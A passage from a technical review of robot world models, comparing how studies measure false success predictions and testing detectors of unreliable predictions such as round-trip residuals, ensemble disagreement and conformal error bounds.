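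In a more extreme test, Xu and colleagues labelled every changed sequence as a failure, including the 580 that had succeeded. The resulting model gave values above 0.5 to 10% of the failures in the training data, compared with 17% for CureWM. A test that included only failures would therefore have ranked it as the better model, even though its average value for successful actions was only 0.147.

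CureWM also raised the share of successful sequences wrongly valued at or below 0.5, from 31% to 38% overall and from 35% to 68% for sequences with a tilted wrist. Three more training runs left between 38% and 43% of failures above 0.5, so the 30% in the table is the best of four results. On the real robot arm, the number of failed cup attempts that the model predicted would look like successes fell from 27 of 30 to 10 of 30, but repairing the model on cups did not help it predict failures at picking up cubes.

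Distinguishing successes from failures more accurately did not make the robot succeed more often. Cosmos Policy also chooses the robot's actions, so retraining it changes its behaviour as well as its predictions. In RoboCasa, a version trained on failed and successful grasps distinguished successes from failures slightly better than the original, but it opened a drawer in 17 of 30 attempts, down from 28 before retraining. Xu and colleagues then had the model choose the highest-valued of several candidate actions, and found no statistically established improvement in task success. Choosing among candidates helps only if some would succeed and others fail, and if the model can tell which. The policy's candidate actions may differ from one another much less than a demonstration differs from a deliberately spoiled copy.

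### False success after a spoiled action

The kinds of spoiled action in these tests came from *MiraBench*, a benchmark by Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026). They gave world models instructions that should lead to failure and asked people whether the resulting video still showed success. These raters saw success in 60.0% of 30 clips from DreamDojo-2B, 37.9% of 29 clips from Happy Horse, and none of 29 clips from Wan2.1. With so few clips, the 95% intervals are wide, at about 42% to 75% for DreamDojo-2B and 0 to 12% for Wan2.1.

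The difference is too large to be chance, but it doesn't show that Wan2.1 predicts the effects of actions better. DreamDojo-2B received altered motor commands and had to predict their effect. Wan2.1 only had to illustrate a sentence that described the failure, for instance that the robot releases its grip before reaching the crate.

The true outcomes are also uncertain, because Yang and colleagues assumed, without executing them, that all the altered actions would fail. When Xu and colleagues executed sequences altered in the same six ways on LIBERO, 1,196 of 1,680 still succeeded. Even at full strength, making the arm overshoot caused failure in only 8 of 56 attempts. The two studies used different robots and different strengths of change, so Xu and colleagues' results don't apply directly to DreamDojo-2B, but some of its "false" successes may have been correct.

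Yang and colleagues also give conflicting figures for a broader measure, the share of clips with any bias towards success. This share is 23.3% for DreamDojo-2B and 50.0% for Wan2.1 in their pilot table, but 83.3% and 3.4% in their later analysis, which reverses the order of the two models.

Their automated scores offer some further evidence on success-heavy training. Additional training on mostly successful demonstrations raised the small DreamDojo model's task completion from 14% to 92%, but its score for preserving failures fell from 48.7 to 23.1. The larger model's completion rose just as much, but its failure score was already low and stayed at 12.8.

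### What the agreement measures capture

*DreamTrue* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared two world models with a simulator on the same actions. In the simulator, four policies attempted three two-armed tasks in two visual settings, with ten episodes for each of the 24 combinations. They succeeded in 96 of the 240 attempts. The researchers then fed the recorded actions to Ctrl-World and to their own model, DreamTrue. People judged whether each imagined attempt succeeded, without knowing which model had produced it.

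| Measure | Ctrl-World | DreamTrue |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute gap in success rate | 12.9 points | 7.1 points |
| Mean signed gap | +5.4 points | +0.4 points |
| Correlation | 0.860 | 0.964 |
| Rank correlation | 0.850 | 0.937 |
| Failures shown as successes | 26 of 144 | 12 of 144 |
| Successes shown as failures | 13 of 96 | 11 of 96 |

The signed gap measures whether a model is optimistic or pessimistic on balance, but opposite errors cancel. DreamTrue was wrong about 23 of 240 episodes, but its 12 false successes and 11 false failures leave a net error of one episode. The absolute gap prevents errors in different combinations from cancelling, but a false success and a false failure in the same combination still cancel, so only the counts for individual episodes include every mistake.

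Correlation measures how closely the imagined and executed rates follow a straight line, whatever the line is. A model that rated every policy at 50% plus half its true success rate would have a correlation of 1, even though it would predict 50% success for a policy that always fails. Rank correlation depends only on the order of the policies, so it is the natural measure for choosing the best of several, but it can't show whether any of them is good enough to deploy.

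Ctrl-World overestimates weak policies more than strong ones. If $x$ is the executed success rate, the line fitted to its estimates is $0.919x+0.087$, so a policy with 10% success gets a score of about 18%, while one with 90% gets about 91%. One reason for the difference is that a weak policy fails more often, so there are more failures that the model can wrongly predict as successes. The line fitted to DreamTrue's estimates, $1.032x-0.009$, gives about 9% and 92% for the same two policies.

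DreamTrue's developers had trained it to avoid impossible interactions. They changed recorded movements, generated a video for each, and rewarded the model when a network trained on human judgments detected no visible defects. On 160 changed movements, this training cut the share of videos with interaction defects from 48% to 6%. Nobody executed these movements, so the test measures whether the videos look physically possible, not whether they show the right outcome. Li and colleagues did not report the success-rate comparison for the version without this training. DreamTrue had also learned from recordings in the same simulator, so the smaller gap may have several causes.

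### Weak policies, strong policies and unfamiliar positions

Replaying recorded actions is the easier test because the imagined images cannot influence the robot's actions. In a closed-loop test, the policy chooses each action after seeing the model's latest images. If the model shows an object in the gripper after a missed grasp, the policy may continue as if the grasp had worked.

*GroundedDream* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) ran closed-loop tests on policies at different stages of training. Ctrl-World and the paper's own model before its final training both overestimated the policies' success rates, especially those of the weak policies. For example, one policy turned on a stove in 42% of simulator trials, while the two models estimated 54% and 58%. The final training used recorded policy runs, including failures, to train the model to produce rollouts that a second network could not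 distinguish from real ones with the same actions. The estimate for the stove policy then fell to 50%. Across all the tested stages of one policy, π0, the correlation between estimated and simulator success rates rose from 0.817 to 0.959.

Another experiment kept a policy fixed and moved a bowl outside the range of positions in the world model's training data. Each row covers 25 starting positions.

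| Task and bowl position | Simulator | Before final training | After final training |
|---|---|---|---|
| First task, familiar | 68% | 60% | 64% |
| First task, unfamiliar | 0% | 36% | 4% |
| Second task, familiar | 84% | 100% | 92% |
| Second task, unfamiliar | 68% | 88% | 76% |

In the first task, the earlier model predicted a slightly lower success rate than the policy achieved at familiar positions. At unfamiliar positions, the policy never succeeded, but the model predicted success more than a third of the time. The close match at familiar positions therefore did not indicate how accurate the model would be where the policy failed.

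Other results are more favourable. HF-WM, another world model, reached a correlation of 0.983 over six policies, and PlayWorld reached 0.88. These are good signs for ranking policies, but with only six policies, HF-WM's correlation is uncertain. Under the usual statistical assumptions, its 95% interval runs from about 0.85 to nearly 1. A high correlation is also easier to get when the policies vary widely in quality than when they are similar.

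Models can also underestimate success rates. PrimeSim's reference model does so for the strongest policies, by 12 to 18 percentage points. A developer who relied on it might reject a policy that was ready for use, or fail to notice that a new version had improved.

### Errors of the video and errors of its judge

An imagined success rate depends on the video and on whoever decides that the video shows success. Liu and colleagues tested their automated judge separately, on 500 simulator videos with known outcomes. It recognised 268 of 276 successes but also accepted 24 of 224 failures. For a policy with true success rate $p$, a judge with these error rates would therefore count

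$$0.971\,p+0.107\,(1-p)$$

as successes, even if the videos were perfect. A policy with 10% success would get about 19%, and one with 90% would get about 88%. This is nearly the same overrating of weak policies as in Ctrl-World's fitted line, but with no error at all in the world model. People judged the videos in that comparison, so this particular classifier cannot be the cause there.

The judge's errors are too small to explain the worst result in the bowl test. If every attempt failed, those errors would produce a success rate of about 11%, but the measured rate was 36%. The rest of the gap probably comes from the generated video, although the judge may also make more mistakes on generated images than on the simulator images it was trained on.

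The measure that Xu and colleagues used for video also overstated the models' optimism. On 15 failed cup attempts, it classed 13 of the original model's predictions as success-like, while most human raters saw success in only 8. Both counts were lower for CureWM, at 6 and 0. MiraBench's automated judge matched human judgements on 88% of clips, but it detected only a third of the clips in which Happy Horse had ignored the spoiled action.

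Researchers can separate the judge's errors from errors in the imagined video by having the same judge assess both that video and a recording of the same actions. Any mistakes on the recording are the judge's. If the judge is right about the recording but wrong about the imagined attempt, the imagined video is probably the cause.

### When a planner optimises against the model

All these comparisons use policies or actions chosen without using the world model. A planner instead chooses actions because the model predicts they will succeed, so it favors the model's false successes, like the missed grasps in the previous section.

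DreamTrue's results show that the reliability of imagined successes depends on which actions are tried, even when the search doesn't favour the model's errors. In the 240 episodes, 85 of the 97 imagined successes were real, or 88%, but 40% of all attempts in that test succeeded. If only 5% of a planner's candidates would really work and the error rates stayed the same, just 36% of the imagined successes would be real. That share would be even lower if the search moved towards the model's mistakes. The correlation measured on the original policies would not reveal either problem.

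Liu and colleagues trained policies inside a world model and then measured their success when executed. On two bowl-placement tasks, the starting policies succeeded in 42% and 74% of simulator trials. Training in an earlier version of the model, from before its final training, raised these rates to averages of 73% and 77% over three runs, and training in the final version raised them to 88% and 97%. On four real-robot tasks, the starting policies succeeded 31% of the time on average, compared with 39% after training in the earlier model and 51% after training in the final one. Even an optimistic model was useful for training, and a more accurate one led to better policies.

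They also replayed imagined actions in the simulator during training to check whether the predicted rewards matched the simulated outcomes. Agreement should have fallen if the policy was increasingly exploiting the model, but the F1 score, averaged over successes and failures with 100 as perfect agreement, rose from 63 to 80 in the earlier model and from 70 to 86 in the final one. This is evidence against runaway exploitation on that task. However, the score doesn't show how many of the remaining errors were false successes, and 50 rounds of gradual policy training test the model less severely than a planner that compares thousands of plans at every step would. The world model also stayed fixed during training, and Liu and colleagues warn that a policy that keeps changing may reach states the model's training data did not cover.

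## Tests of methods that detect unreliable predictions

If a robot could tell which predictions are unreliable, it could replan, slow down or ask for help before acting on a bad one. In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) looked for warning signs in a video world model they had trained on 200 simulated tasks. They define a hallucination as a prediction that looks plausible but differs from what really happens, and they describe three types. In a perceptual hallucination, the encoder and decoder already get the present scene wrong, for example by replacing an unfamiliar maze with one from the training data. In an action-marginalised hallucination, the predicted future barely depends on the action. In a scene-diverging hallucination, an impossible event occurs partway through a rollout, such as the ball in Pong teleporting back into play after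 a point.

### Three signals that need no labels

The round-trip residual decodes the predicted code $\hat z$ into an image, encodes that image again and measures how far the code has moved:

$$u_r=\left\|\hat z-\mathrm{Encode}(\mathrm{Decode}(\hat z))\right\|$$

Flow instability measures how much the predicted next code changes during the later denoising steps. Seed variance measures how much the predicted code varies across random starting noise, given the same history and action. All three measures also rise with more movement in the scene, so Hansen and Wang divide them by the average movement in each task.

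On 9,000 held-out sequences of 24 frames, each signal had an absolute rank correlation of about 0.80 with rollout quality, measured as how much closer the predicted frames were to the real ones than copies of the last observed frame were. Hansen and Wang also tested whether the signals could identify the tasks where the model ignored actions or where its rollouts were no better than such copies. The table gives the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-failure; chance is 0.5.

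| Signal | Actions ignored | Rollout diverges |
|---|---|---|
| Round-trip residual | 0.887 | 0.919 |
| Flow instability | 0.868 | 0.939 |
| Seed variance | 0.873 | 0.934 |
| Scene movement alone | 0.803 | 0.927 |

The amount of movement was almost as informative about diverging rollouts as the signals were. In a nearly still scene, it is hard to predict the next frame more accurately than by copying the last one, and dividing by a small amount of movement makes every signal large. Part of the correlation may therefore reflect how much moves in a task rather than how wrong the model is. The AUROCs also compare whole tasks, so they don't measure how well a signal finds a single bad step.

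A wrong prediction can pass all three checks. If a gripper misses a cube but the model predicts a successful lift, the predicted image still looks ordinary and passes the round-trip check. A model that assigns this outcome very high probability also converges on it quickly, regardless of the random noise.

### Better scores, worse planning

Hansen and Wang's own results show that these measures can improve while decisions get worse. They fine-tuned the model on several tasks, including ten it had never seen, using 50 recorded runs per task, and varied how the agent had behaved in those runs. The table gives results on the ten new tasks. The shuffle ratio is the prediction error with actions swapped between sequences, divided by the error with the correct actions. A value near 1 means that the actions have little effect on the model's predictions.

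| Fine-tuning data | Rollout quality (dB) | Round-trip residual | Shuffle ratio | Planning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −12.52 | 3.77 | 1.29 | 0.276 |
| Agent does nothing | +0.66 | 1.49 | 1.55 | 0.163 |
| Random actions | +2.66 | 1.20 | 2.00 | 0.228 |
| Actions with a high predicted residual | +3.00 | 1.14 | 2.00 | 0.325 |
| Expert | +2.84 | 1.13 | 2.04 | 0.362 |
| Human play | +3.89 | 1.00 | 2.42 | 0.362 |

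After training on runs in which the agent did nothing, the model produced far better images of the new tasks, its residual fell by more than half, and even the shuffle ratio improved. But the planning score fell from 0.276 to 0.163, not far above the 0.118 of random behaviour. The training runs show what the scene looks like but not how the agent's actions change it. They also contain few rewards, so the reward predictor may have become worse too.

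Among the fine-tuned models, those with lower residuals had equal or higher planning scores. This pattern did not hold between the original model and the fine-tuned ones, whose encoder and decoder had changed. The residual measures consistency with a model's own encoder and decoder, so retraining them can lower it without predicting the effects of actions any better. Each planning score averages only three episodes per task, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

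### Detecting states that cannot follow

Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues (2026), in *MEND*, trained a separate network to judge whether one latent state could follow another. They took real transitions, added noise to the next state, and taught the network $s_\theta$ the direction back towards the states that really occur. At test time, the length of this correction is the alarm signal:

$$\mathcal D=\left\|s_\theta(\hat z_{t+1}\mid z_t)\right\|^2$$

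Each patch of the image has its own code, so the length of the correction for each patch also shows where the error is.

The test of MEND used a frozen world model in two navigation environments and counted the half of the predictions with the larger errors as wrong. MEND detected wrong predictions with an AUROC of 0.80 in Wall and 0.69 in PointMaze, compared with 0.65 and 0.63 for a single Gaussian fitted to valid states. It was better at locating the wrong patches in PointMaze, where it scored 0.87, than in Wall, where it scored 0.71, on a measure where random guessing scores 0.50. MEND can therefore locate errors well in PointMaze even though it is mediocre at deciding whether a prediction there is wrong.

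MEND doesn't use the action, so it cannot detect a wrong prediction that would have been correct for a different action. If the robot steers left and the model shows it going right, the predicted state is reachable, so MEND does not flag it. Alrasheed and colleagues tried to detect such errors with a network that infers the action from the two states, but its AUROC was 0.49, no better than chance. They suggest that the world model's wrong predictions still tend to be consistent with the action it received.

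Applying the correction reduced the error of single predictions by 6.4% in Wall and 3.0% in PointMaze. The paper did not test whether this helps a controller. The test environments are deterministic, so any large departure from the recorded next state counts as an error. In an environment where the same action can lead to several outcomes, this labelling would also mark valid predictions as wrong.

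### Checking a plan before acting on it

Diffusion planners generate a whole path at once, and some of these paths go through walls. Lee, Kim and Choi (2023), in *Refining Diffusion Planner for Reliable Behavior Synthesis*, detect them by adding noise to a finished plan $\tau$, letting the same diffusion model remove it, and measuring how far the restored plan lies from the original:

$$\mathrm{gap}(\tau)=\mathbb{E}_\epsilon\left[\left\|\tau-\mathrm{restore}(\tau+\sigma\epsilon)\right\|\right]$$

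The idea is that the model can restore a familiar path but will replace an impossible one with a different one. In a large maze, plans that crossed walls had larger gaps than normal plans, and plans with larger gaps earned less reward.

Lee and colleagues also prove that a suitable threshold keeps both missed errors and false alarms rare. The proof assumes that the diffusion model's score, the gradient of its log-density, always has a small magnitude for normal plans and a magnitude larger by a fixed margin for faulty ones. This nearly assumes that the model can already distinguish the two. If the model has learned to treat a path through a wall as normal, it will restore that path, and the gap between the original and restored plans will be small.

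SAGE, a method from Lu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Diffusion Planners by Self-Supervised Action Gating with Energies*, uses a second model as the judge. An encoder turns the planned states into codes $z_k$, and a predictor $f$ estimates each next code from the current one and the planned action $a_k$. The plan's energy is the average mismatch over its first $K$ steps:

$$E(\tau)=\frac1K\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\left\|f(z_k,a_k)-z_{k+1}\right\|_1$$

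With $K=10$, the planner discards the 20% of candidates with the highest energy. From the rest, it chooses the plan with the highest value after subtracting a penalty proportional to the plan's energy.

Lu and colleagues tested the energy by shuffling the actions within short stretches of recorded runs. The energy identified the altered steps with AUROCs from 0.94 to 0.99. However, the predictor's training had included a term that rewards a large error when the actions don't match the states, so the test resembles the training. MEND is trained to remove artificial noise, so Alrasheed and colleagues avoided a similar problem by not using such noise for their main results.

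The rewards are more direct evidence. Across 18 simulated tasks, adding SAGE to a strong planner raised the average score from 95.6 to 97.7, a gain of 2.1 points (95% interval 1.4 to 2.8). The gain on the three maze tasks was not statistically significant. The generator and critic stayed the same, so better selection explains the improvement.

SAGE cannot detect a fault after the tenth step, and it can favour plans that depend on luck when an action has several possible outcomes. In the A-or-B choice, suppose the predictor has learned only action B's more common outcome, a payoff of +2. A plan with that payoff has zero energy, while a plan with the possible payoff of −4 looks faulty. The filter therefore keeps the first plan and removes the second, which could have revealed the risk of choosing B.

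### Recognising several possible outcomes

A model that predicts a mixture of outcomes can report how many there are, and a robot could then act more cautiously. Sedlmeier, Kölle and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Multimodality in World Models*, compared four measures of this kind. The simplest is the entropy of the mixture's weights $\pi_i$, scaled to run from 0 to 1 for $K$ components:

$$\mathrm{MCE}=-\frac{1}{\log K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\pi_i\log\pi_i$$

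The entropy of the weights is 0.88 for B's outcomes, which have weights of 0.7 and 0.3. But it would be 1 for two equally weighted components that predict the same state. The other three measures avoid this mistake by comparing the components' predictions. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, for example, is zero when all the components are identical.

Sedlmeier and colleagues ran a test with known answers in the platform game Coinrun, where each action has one result. They hid the action from the model in half the time steps, so that any of four next states could follow. Across 10 training runs for each mixture size, average entropy and average Jensen–Shannon divergence were always higher when the action was hidden. The other two measures reliably separated the cases only with more than five or six mixture components. The comparison uses averages, so it doesn't show how often a detector would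 misclassify a single state.

These measures describe the model's prediction, which may be wrong. If the model leaves out B's bad outcome, the entropy falls from 0.88 to 0, so the wrong prediction looks safer than the correct one. Hansen and Wang's seed variance has the same weakness. The variance of the payoffs is 7.56 under an exact model of B but 0 under a model that always predicts +2.

### Disagreement as an alarm

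Offline agents often avoid situations where ensemble members disagree. *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (2020) instead rewards an agent for seeking them, measuring disagreement as the variance of the members' average predictions. Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, asked whether disagreement also indicates physical error. They trained three latent predictors for Push-T, and a separate network that estimates the block's position from a latent code so they could measure errors in pixels.

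Disagreement among the models tracked physical error fairly well for single steps in familiar conditions, with a rank correlation of 0.56. When the models had to continue from their own predictions, as they do in planning, the correlation fell to 0.22 by the fifteenth step.

Khan and Šiljak then changed the environment partway through 200 runs and compared each run with an otherwise identical one without the change. The models predicted one step at a time from real images, so the change could affect their input.

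| Change | Physical error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Slippery floor | × 2.79 | × 0.77 |
| Higher friction | × 1.45 | × 1.07 |
| Unexpected shove, at that step | × 11.2 | × 1.00 |

Changing the lighting, which leaves the physics unchanged, raised disagreement by a factor of 1.13, more than any physical change did. On the slippery floor, an alarm set to go off in 5% of normal runs went off in only 2%. The images did contain evidence of the slippery floor, since a simple classifier could recognise it from the same latent codes with an AUROC of 0.77, but the predictors did not use that evidence. When Khan and Šiljak replaced the earlier frames with copies of the current one, which removed all evidence of the block's motion, prediction error changed by at most a few per cent.

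They conclude that a more varied ensemble would not help, since no member uses the motion that reveals the change. This is reasonable, but they did not train such an ensemble. Their ensemble members were trained for only about 5% as many steps as the original model, though the original model did not use the block's motion either. The study covers one task.

Other tests find that disagreement works best near the training data. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.678 between disagreement and errors in predicted image features on data from a policy trained for the task, but only 0.027 on data from random behaviour. In the recurrent models in *Biased Dreams* (2026), long rollouts drifted towards familiar latent states. Disagreement could then shrink as the true error grew, and predicted rewards tended to be too high. Khan and Šiljak did not see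 this drift, since disagreement kept rising over 50 steps. Even so, it became a poor guide to which predictions were wrong.

### When every member omits the same outcome

Suppose that $M$ ensemble members give an outcome probabilities $\hat p_1,\dots,\hat p_M$, with average $\bar p$, and that its true probability is $p$. Their average squared error splits into two parts:

$$\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}(\hat p_i-p)^2=(\bar p-p)^2+\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}(\hat p_i-\bar p)^2$$

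Disagreement measures only the right-hand part. If every member gives B's bad outcome a probability of 0 instead of the correct 0.3, their squared error is 0.09 and their disagreement is 0. Drawing more samples or adding more members of the same kind leaves the disagreement at 0.

Training each ensemble member on a different resample of the data helps detect an outcome only if the data contain it. If an action crashed once in 20 recorded trials, each resample has a 36% chance of missing that crash, but the chance that five resamples all miss it is below 1%. Disagreement among members can therefore reveal an outcome that the data barely cover. However, a training method that drops modes can make every member omit an outcome that appears in all of their training data.

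Checking whether models agree cannot reveal a consistent error that they all share. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) describes this limit for language models that judge answers, where such an error produces no contradiction between the judges.

To detect a shared omission, researchers need information from outside the ensemble. Held-out outcomes are the most direct source, because a single event to which the model assigned zero probability proves the omission. But rare events take many trials to observe. A 95% chance of seeing an outcome at least once requires 59 trials if its probability is 5% and 299 if it is 1%.

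Tests should include actions that the planner chose. Suppose that a model predicts certain success for 1,000 recorded actions, 20 of which came from a planner. If the other 980 all succeed but only 14 of the planner's 20 do, the overall success rate is 99.4%, and a reliability curve, which plots predicted against observed frequencies, looks almost perfect. A curve for the planner's actions alone would show 70% success where the model predicted 100%.

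If a model's predictions stay equally accurate when the actions are shuffled, the model isn't using the actions. A model that passes this test can still omit one of an action's possible outcomes, which is called a dropped mode.

Comparing predicted with achieved return tests the planner's choices, though a gap can also come from the reward function or the critic. Some trials have to use actions with low predicted returns to find good actions whose returns the model underestimates.

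### Error bounds from held-out outcomes

Conformal prediction measures a trained model's errors on held-out transitions, finds the distance that 90% of those errors fall within, and draws a region of that radius around each new prediction. If the new transitions are exchangeable with the held-out ones, which roughly means that they come from the same conditions, the region contains the real outcome at least 90% of the time.

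An error bound calibrated on one set of actions can fail when a planner chooses different ones. Mittal and Gupta (2026) measured this effect in *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, using 192 recorded transitions of a real robot arm. The world model made larger errors on larger movements. Without changing the model, they calibrated the bound on samples that favoured small movements and tested it on samples that favoured large ones. Under the strongest shift, regions meant to cover 90% of outcomes covered only 55.0%.

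The correction gives each calibration error a weight equal to how much more often the new policy produces that situation:

$$w(s,a)=\frac{d_{\text{new}}(s)}{d_{\text{old}}(s)}\cdot\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)}$$

Here $d$ is how often each policy reaches a state. With weights learned by a classifier, coverage returned to 90.9%. The classifier's input was the same measure of movement that defined the shift, which made the weights unusually easy to learn. Weighting also reduced the effective size of the calibration set from 500 samples to about 73. If the planner takes an action that the old policy never took, the ratio is undefined and the guarantee no longer applies.

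*Pixels to Proofs* (2026) handles unfamiliar states by requiring the predicted error regions to stay inside the part of the latent space that the calibration data cover. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) instead adjusts the size of the region while the robot runs, based on the errors the robot has just observed, and judges safety by the worst value inside the region. This adjustment can respond to a change that disagreement misses. On Khan and Šiljak's slippery floor, the difference between predicted and observed latent codes roughly doubled, but a robot can measure this difference only after it has acted.

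Even a correct prediction region can leave out a rare outcome. If B pays +2 in 70% of trials and −4 in the rest, a model that predicts only +2 has an error of 0 or 6, and a 90% region must extend to −4. If −4 occurred in only 5% of trials, the region would shrink to +2 alone and still meet its 90% guarantee.

Safety filters often bound the more relevant error, the probability of accepting an action that leads to failure. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) measures the refusals that result from this bound. If safe and unsafe situations have the same latent code, the filter must treat them the same way, so a strict limit on accepted failures makes it refuse many safe actions.

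### How many alarms are right

The usefulness of an alarm also depends on how common errors are. Suppose 2% of predicted steps are wrong, and a detector catches 90% of the errors but also flags 10% of correct steps. Among 1,000 steps, it catches 18 of the 20 errors and raises 98 false alarms, so only 18 of its 116 alarms, or about 16%, are correct. In a test where half the steps are wrong, as in MEND's, 90% of the same detector's alarms would be correct.

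False alarms also add up over a plan. If they occur independently at each step, 88% of entirely correct 20-step plans would be flagged at least once. A planner that rejected every flagged plan would discard most of its correct plans.

A planner that disproportionately selects the model's wrong predictions makes errors more frequent, which by itself makes each alarm more likely to be correct. But these errors may also be harder to detect. The table shows both effects with the false-alarm rate fixed at 10%.

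| Steps that are wrong | Errors detected | Alarms that are right | Unflagged steps that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 90% | 16% | 0.2% |
| 20% | 90% | 69% | 2.7% |
| 20% | 30% | 43% | 16% |

In the last row, the alarms are right more often than in ordinary use, but one in six steps that pass the check is wrong. Researchers cannot tell from a detector's record on ordinary data which row applies to a planner. To find out, they have to execute a sample of the planner's chosen steps, including some that raised no alarm.

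### When the planner optimises the detector's score

Once a planner uses a detector to reject or penalise suspicious plans, it searches for plans with high predicted value and a low alarm score. These include plans on which both the model and the detector are wrong. Suppose the detector catches each faulty plan with 90% probability, independently of the others, and every faulty plan has a higher predicted value than every sound one. With one faulty candidate, the planner chooses a faulty plan 10% of the time. With ten, the figure is about 65%, and with a hundred, it chooses one almost always. Similar plans share errors, so the real increase would usually be slower.

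Lee and colleagues observed this kind of failure. They trained a network to predict the restoration gap and used its gradient to steer the diffusion model towards plans with smaller gaps. This raised the average score in the large maze from 123.5 to 135.4. But as they gave the planner more computation, it began to find plans that exploited the network's errors, and performance fell. They then added a penalty for predictions that depend too heavily on a few isolated steps. The penalty raised the score in the standard test to 143.9, and the planner did better with it than without it as computation increased.

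SAGE uses its energy only to choose among finished candidates, which gives the planner less freedom to exploit the energy. In a maze test with 500 candidates, ordinary selection sometimes chose paths through walls, and SAGE's filter suppressed those paths. Lu and colleagues show only example paths, not how often each method failed. They also found that too large a penalty lowers performance, because the planner then ranks plans that are easy to predict above plans that earn more reward.

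The risk is smaller when an agent uses high alarm scores to choose where to collect data. Hansen and Wang did this by carrying out the action sequences with the highest predicted round-trip residuals and training the model on the outcomes. The planning score rose to 0.325, compared with 0.228 after the same number of runs with random actions. A false alarm wastes a trial but cannot put a false outcome into the training data, because the environment supplies the result. This kind of exploration still does not direct the agent to situations where the model is wrong but the alarm stays low.
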